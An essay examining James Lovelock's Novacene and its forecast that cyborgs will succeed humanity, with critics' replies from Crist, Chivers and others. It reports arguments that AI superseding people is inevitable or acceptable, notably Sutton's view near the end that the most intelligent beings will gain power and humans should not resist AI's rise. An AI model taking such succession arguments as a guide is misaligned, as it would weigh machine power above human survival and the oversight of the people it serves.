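Lovelock's usual argument against settling Mars was based on human needs. *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock’s latest book Novacene*, an Earth Day essay, quotes him as saying it would be less cruel to let would-be colonists build their cells on the Antarctic ice cap, where "at least the air is breathable". Breathable air would not matter to a cyborg. If the cyborgs left Earth, they would have less reason to harm us, but they would also have no reason to keep cooling the planet.

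### "Initially at least"

Lovelock thought the arrangement might not last. In the Nautilus extract, he writes that we need not be afraid because "initially at least" these beings will need us and the whole organic world. In the text reprinted by Fisk, he writes that the new electronic life might prefer to collaborate "for a while at least". A few paragraphs later he adds, "Eventually, organic Gaia will probably die."

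The Earth Day essay cites pages of *Novacene* in which Lovelock describes how electronic light collectors might replace plants and oxygen levels might fall. Regulation of the planet would continue, but it would no longer aim at "sustaining our form of biosphere alone". In Powell's account for NBC, trees might bear batteries instead of fruit, and the sky would turn from blue to brown. People would starve long before they suffocated, because nearly all our food depends on plants, while the oxygen already in the air would last many thousands of years. By this stage the cyborgs would be keeping the planet habitable for themselves, so Lovelock must have expected that they would eventually not need organic life to cool it.

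Published accounts of how long the Novacene will last differ by a factor of ten million. Appleyard writes in his later profile that Lovelock gives it "about a century", because change will be so rapid in a world run by cyborgs. Appleyard adds that what follows is unknowable but need not be catastrophic for humans. Powell reports that it could last a billion years or so, until the Sun makes the Earth unbearable even for synthetic life. Both figures are paraphrases, and Lovelock's own words are vaguer. In his BBC remark, quoted in Griffin's report, he said only "for heaven knows how long", and he told Powell that the age of cyborgs would be "the final era of life, I think".

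A billion years fits Lovelock's description of the Novacene as a final era better than a century does, unless he expected life on Earth to end remarkably soon. The longer figure also fits his 2015 remark about heat-resistant silicon. But he gave organic life several hundred million years at most, so we would be gone for most of a Novacene that long. If Appleyard's figure of a century is right, the whole age could end within the lifetime of some children born today.

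## Why he did not mind, and what his critics answered

Lovelock expected organic Gaia to die eventually, so the cyborgs' need for a cool planet could only explain why humans would last for a while. He accepted human extinction because he cared most that somebody should understand the cosmos, whether human or not.

### The understanders

Lovelock opens *Novacene* by saying that the universe is 13.8 billion years old and that for nearly all that time it did not know it existed. He says it began to wake only when people had instruments for observing the night sky and started to think about what they saw. In a passage quoted in the London Review of Books, he writes that the cosmos "has awoken to self-knowledge" through us alone. He calls us "understanders", meaning that we analyse and speculate about the world and the cosmos. Meehan Crist thought this a rather narrow view of what makes human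 thinking interesting.

Lovelock argued that only humans understand the cosmos, and that they can't last because no species does. He thought cyborgs would understand it better than we do. If understanding is what matters most, their arrival would preserve the most important thing about us and make our disappearance bearable. *Novacene* describes humans as preparing "to hand the gift of knowing on to new forms of intelligent beings". As Appleyard quotes it, the book continues, "Do not be depressed by this. We have played our part."

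Appleyard may have polished those sentences, but the idea is much older than the book. Lovelock (1979), in *A new look at life on Earth*, wrote that Gaia "is now through us awake and aware of herself". He added that we were perhaps not the first species to have this role, "nor possibly the last", and suggested the great whales as another candidate because of their enormous brains. In that book, understanding had practical uses, such as perhaps letting us foresee an ice age or deflect an asteroid with hydrogen bombs. By 2019 he valued it for its own sake, and wanted somebody to understand the whole universe.

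In 2016, as Johnston reported, Lovelock had used similar ideas to argue that human survival was crucial. In *Novacene* he gives the job of understanding to cyborgs, but until they can do it, his reasoning favours protecting humans. If we are alone in the universe and died out a year before machines could manage without us, nobody would be left to understand anything, so the argument supports a careful handover much better than a quick one.

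### "Where are they?"

Lovelock had two arguments that we are alone. He took the first from the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked about aliens over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, "Where are they?" The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across. Travellers moving at 1 per cent of the speed of light could cross it in 10 million years, roughly a thousandth of its age. If technological civilisations were common, one should have reached us long ago.

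In the extract that Nautilus published, Lovelock argues that an earlier species like us would have built AI, which might by now dominate the universe and be easy for astronomers to detect. They have detected nothing, so he concludes that there was no such species. But the sky would look just as empty if civilisations usually destroyed themselves soon after developing powerful technology. In that case, Fermi's question would be a reason to worry about the Novacene.

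His second argument, which he gave to Science Focus, was that the universe is too young for an understanding organism to have evolved twice. He said evolution took 3.7 billion years to produce one, "almost a third of the age of the cosmos". The fraction is closer to a quarter, and the age of the universe doesn't rule out an earlier case. Astronomers have found five rocky planets around Kepler-444, a star about 11.2 billion years old. Those planets are too hot for life, but a cooler one of the same age, developing at the Earth's pace, would have produced an understanding organism about 2 billion years before the Earth formed.

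Our late arrival is better evidence that intelligence is rare. In a passage that Appleyard quotes, Lovelock writes that if the solar system had taken a billion years longer to evolve, we would not be here, because we would not have had time to learn to cope with the Sun's heat. On his figures, life had used up about nine tenths of its time on Earth before we appeared. We should expect this if nearly all planets become uninhabitable before intelligence can evolve. The physicist Brandon Carter made a similar argument in 1983. The argument is respectable, although it depends on a single planet.

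Tom Chivers complained in UnHerd that Lovelock treated a "huge and ongoing fight" as settled. Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, which searches for intelligent life elsewhere, told Powell that "most advanced intelligence in the universe" is probably synthetic. If Shostak is right, machines may already have succeeded their makers on many planets, and they would go on understanding the cosmos whatever happened on Earth. Our extinction would then be a smaller loss by Lovelock's measure, but he would also have less reason to welcome our cyborgs, because understanding the cosmos would not depend on them.

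Lovelock also suspected that the universe had a purpose, an idea he took from *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), by the cosmologist John Barrow and the physicist Frank Tipler. The modest form of the anthropic principle says only that observers must find themselves in a universe where they can exist. Andrew Watson used similar reasoning when he backed away from Gaia. Barrow and Tipler also discussed a bolder version, in which intelligent information-processing must arise at some point and then never dies out. If that is true and humans can't last for ever, something has to succeed us. In 2015 Lovelock told Newsweek that he was coming round to the view that intelligent life was inevitable "on some planet somewhere", because "all the figures are just right" for us.

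However, the figures would look just right to any observers, whether or not the universe had a purpose. It is also odd that a universe meant to produce beings that understand it came within a billion years of failing. Krzanowski asked why the cosmos would try to understand itself, since it would already need some understanding, or at least an urge towards it, to begin. He called the idea of Gaia directing evolution towards self-awareness a myth, "albeit a nice one".

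Lovelock himself was hesitant about the idea of a cosmic purpose. In the Nautilus extract he gives cyborgs "a small chance" of completing the purpose of the universe, "whatever that may be". When Science Focus asked whether being the source of this intelligence would give humans a sense of meaning, he replied that it was "sheer hubris" to think about your sense of meaning. His argument doesn't need a cosmic purpose, because people can be glad that somebody understands the stars without believing that the stars exist for that reason.

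### A calm older than his interest in AI

Lovelock was calm about mass death years before he wrote about electronic successors. In *Lovelock*, Wade's 2008 interview for The Times, he said that to expect 20 per cent of people to be alive by the end of the century "would be optimistic". He denied that this was pessimistic, because "we are not the end product of evolution" and have "a lot more steps to make". In January 2009 he told New Scientist to expect a "cull" of up to 90 per cent, mainly because there would not be enough food. When the interviewer called this depressing, he answered "Not necessarily" and said, "I don't think 9 billion is better than 1 billion" (excerpt reprinted in the Science Media Centre's *Lovelock*).

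Neither piece mentions AI. By 2015 he was discussing the possibility that computers might inherit the Earth, though he thought it unlikely, and he told Newsweek that he looked "with a great deal of equanimity" on something that would reduce the population to about a billion. He added that it should be "not too rapid", and that condition matters a great deal. The world then had about 7.4 billion people. If each generation were half the size of the one before, the population would fall to a billion in about three generations without anyone dying early. In 2009 he had sounded almost as calm when talking about billions of people starving.

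At that time he placed his hopes in the surviving humans, who had "still to evolve quite a way", but in *Novacene* he placed them in cyborgs. He was calm both before and after this change, so his forecast about AI probably did not cause his calm. Temperament seems to have played a part. When Powell asked how he could remain an optimist about a post-human age, he said that past the age of a hundred an optimistic view "is the only one worth having". That would be a reason to be cheerful about any forecast, though he could still have had a good argument about this one.

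Lovelock repeatedly compared humans to the first photosynthesisers. In 2009 he said that these organisms did enormous damage by releasing oxygen, "a nasty, poisonous gas", but much later proved a great benefit. In 2015 he suggested that we might be as important to Gaia as they were, because we are the first species to "harvest information". In *Novacene* both species set the scene for the next stage of evolution. The comparison allows for the harm we do and still gives us an honourable place. But photosynthesisers still exist, and nearly all life depends on them, so the comparison gives no reason why humans should have to disappear. The organisms that oxygen poisoned also gained nothing from the animals that breathed it more than a billion years later.

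### What he did mind

Lovelock acknowledged that extinction would be painful. In the Nautilus extract, he writes that the Novacene will mark the end of nearly 4 billion years of biological life, and that as humans with emotions we should be "proud as well as sad". He told Science Focus that he was "a bit worried" about the planet's future because he had grandchildren and great-grandchildren, and that things could be "very dodgy in the intervening periods". He told Prospect that nobody can be sure evolution brings change for the better. He was calmest about the distant future, when nobody he knew would be alive.

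Although he could accept machines outliving humanity, Lovelock firmly opposed autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. According to The Economist, he considered work on them as foolish as it was deadly. A review by Bio Based Press says he warned against leaders who want to build such weapons and mostly don't understand them. He had been a conscientious objector in the Second World War, and he told Appleyard in 2019 that he had never stopped being a pacifist and would face any danger, "but not killing someone". His objection to these weapons assumes that people can choose which kinds of AI to build, which is hard to reconcile with his talk of inevitability.

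### Would anybody be there to understand?

Chivers objects in UnHerd that people might build immensely powerful AIs that have no consciousness and experience nothing. Such machines could colonise the galaxy and solve scientific questions with nobody there to observe it or care. He calls this "a Disneyland with no children", a phrase from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. If cyborgs are like that, the cosmos will stop knowing itself when the last human dies, however much physics the machines work out.

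Lovelock had supplied part of this objection himself forty years earlier. In the 1979 book he connected intelligence with the ability to answer questions correctly, and allowed that even a kitchen oven's thermostat has a little. Compared with the oven, he wrote, the system that regulates our body temperature is "intelligent to the point of genius", yet it works below the level of consciousness. So he accepted that a system could be very clever at its task without being aware of anything. AlphaZero's victories show this kind of cleverness. In the Nautilus extract he asks, without answering, whether a young cyborg would react emotionally to a human shout of victory at a sports event.

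He might have replied that understanding requires only information, not inner experience. His suggestion that intelligent life may exist to turn the cosmos into information fits that reply. But a universe full of information that nobody is aware of sounds much like the sleeping universe at the start of his book. Appleyard also reports that Lovelock's "great hope" was for human consciousness to be preserved in the cosmos, and unconscious machines could not preserve it.

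Chivers doesn't claim that machines will lack consciousness, and nobody knows enough about consciousness to be sure either way. If people wrongly deny that machines are conscious, they may treat the machines cruelly, but they can find out and stop. They couldn't correct the opposite mistake if it led them to let humanity die out, because nobody would be left to discover it.

Conscious machines might still have no interest in the universe. Chivers thinks Lovelock's fundamental error was to imagine AIs as human minds that think faster but care about the same things we do. Humans are curious about the stars, but a machine built to sell advertising might be aware of everything it did and never wonder about them.

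### Evolution as an excuse

Even if cyborgs are a product of evolution, it doesn't follow that they are good. Evolution also produced wasps whose larvae eat caterpillars alive. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that writers often move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. When Newsweek asked Lovelock how a society modelled on termites could produce a Beethoven or a Shakespeare, he himself wondered whether evolution "gives two hoots about any of that".

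Most people would agree that understanding is valuable, but Lovelock's argument requires it to matter so much that we could bear to lose everything else about humanity. He doesn't seem to have believed this consistently. He told Science Focus that life "is something to be enjoyed", and a cyborg could know everything about a garden without enjoying it. If understanding were all that counted, it could even be right to kill people to bring better understanders into existence sooner, a conclusion that would have horrified Lovelock, a lifelong pacifist.

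His reminder that every species is doomed is also a weak reason not to mind being superseded. Everyone dies, but we still punish murder, because it matters when and how people die. In 2016 Lovelock estimated that organic life had about 100 million years left. If a billion people were alive at any one time throughout that period, and each lived for 80 years, there would be about 1.25 quadrillion more human lives, over 10,000 times as many as there have been so far. Humanity may not last even a hundredth of that time, but a great deal would still be lost if it ended this century. Lovelock recognized this in the case of whales, which are as doomed as any other species. He wrote in 1979 that hunting them heedlessly to extinction would "surely be a form of genocide".

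Lovelock wanted readers to stop thinking of the Anthropocene as "a great crime against nature", and called it "an expression of nature". Crist objected in the London Review that this makes human violence look natural and spares us from considering the suffering that "a relatively small proportion of humanity" has inflicted on the rest. The first photosynthesisers could not have known that they were poisoning their neighbours, whereas people have known for decades what burning coal does. Crist was writing about climate change, but the objection also applies to AI. A few companies are building the most advanced systems, and most of the people whom cyborgs would supersede have had no say in it, so telling them that they have played their part is little comfort.

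Crist also offered a kinder reading, in which *Novacene* is one man's attempt to make meaning out of his life while believing that humanity is doomed, and so "a rejection of nihilism". Lovelock's last word on the Anthropocene is a "shout of joy" at how much we have learned, and he hopes that our contribution "will not be entirely forgotten". Her reading explains the book's tone well, even though he had told Science Focus that looking for meaning was hubris. Lovelock's argument is strongest if humanity were certain to die out whatever anyone did, because a universe with conscious successors would then be better than one with nobody in it. The reviewer in Resurgence found a similar comfort in seeing humans as a link in the chain of life, which he thought better than "outright extinction", although Lovelock expected extinction as well, only later.

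### Others who expect successors

Ray Kurzweil, the futurist with whom Powell contrasted Lovelock, expects people to merge with their machines. On that view humanity needs no consolation, because we would be among the superintelligent. The roboticist Hans Moravec came closer to Lovelock in *Mind Children* (1988). He described intelligent machines as the children of our minds, who would leave to seek their fortunes while we, their aged parents, faded away. But Moravec expected the machines to inherit human culture, and thought people might transfer their minds into machines. Lovelock's cyborgs would "start from a blank slate", as AlphaZero did. This makes "the gift of knowing" an odd phrase, since AlphaZero owed almost none of its skill to human players.

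Richard Sutton is probably the best-known AI researcher who holds a similar view today. He is a founder of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that AlphaZero used. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) quotes him as saying that some organisations and people stoke fear of AI and "benefit from it". In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the same month, he described AI as "a major transition" for the universe, from things that replicate to things that somebody designs. He argued that succession is inevitable because no single authority speaks for humanity, researchers will work out how intelligence operates, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will eventually gain power. He counted enhanced humans among the possible successors, and said that we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring and be proud of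 them.

Lovelock would have shared that pride. But Sutton expects us to understand how designed intelligence works, while Lovelock thought we would understand cyborgs about as well as a dog understands a genius. Sutton also argues that we have obligations to machines. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his view that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, and that humans should not resist their rise. Lovelock asked how humans might live peacefully with cyborgs, but he did not base his acceptance on cyborgs' rights.
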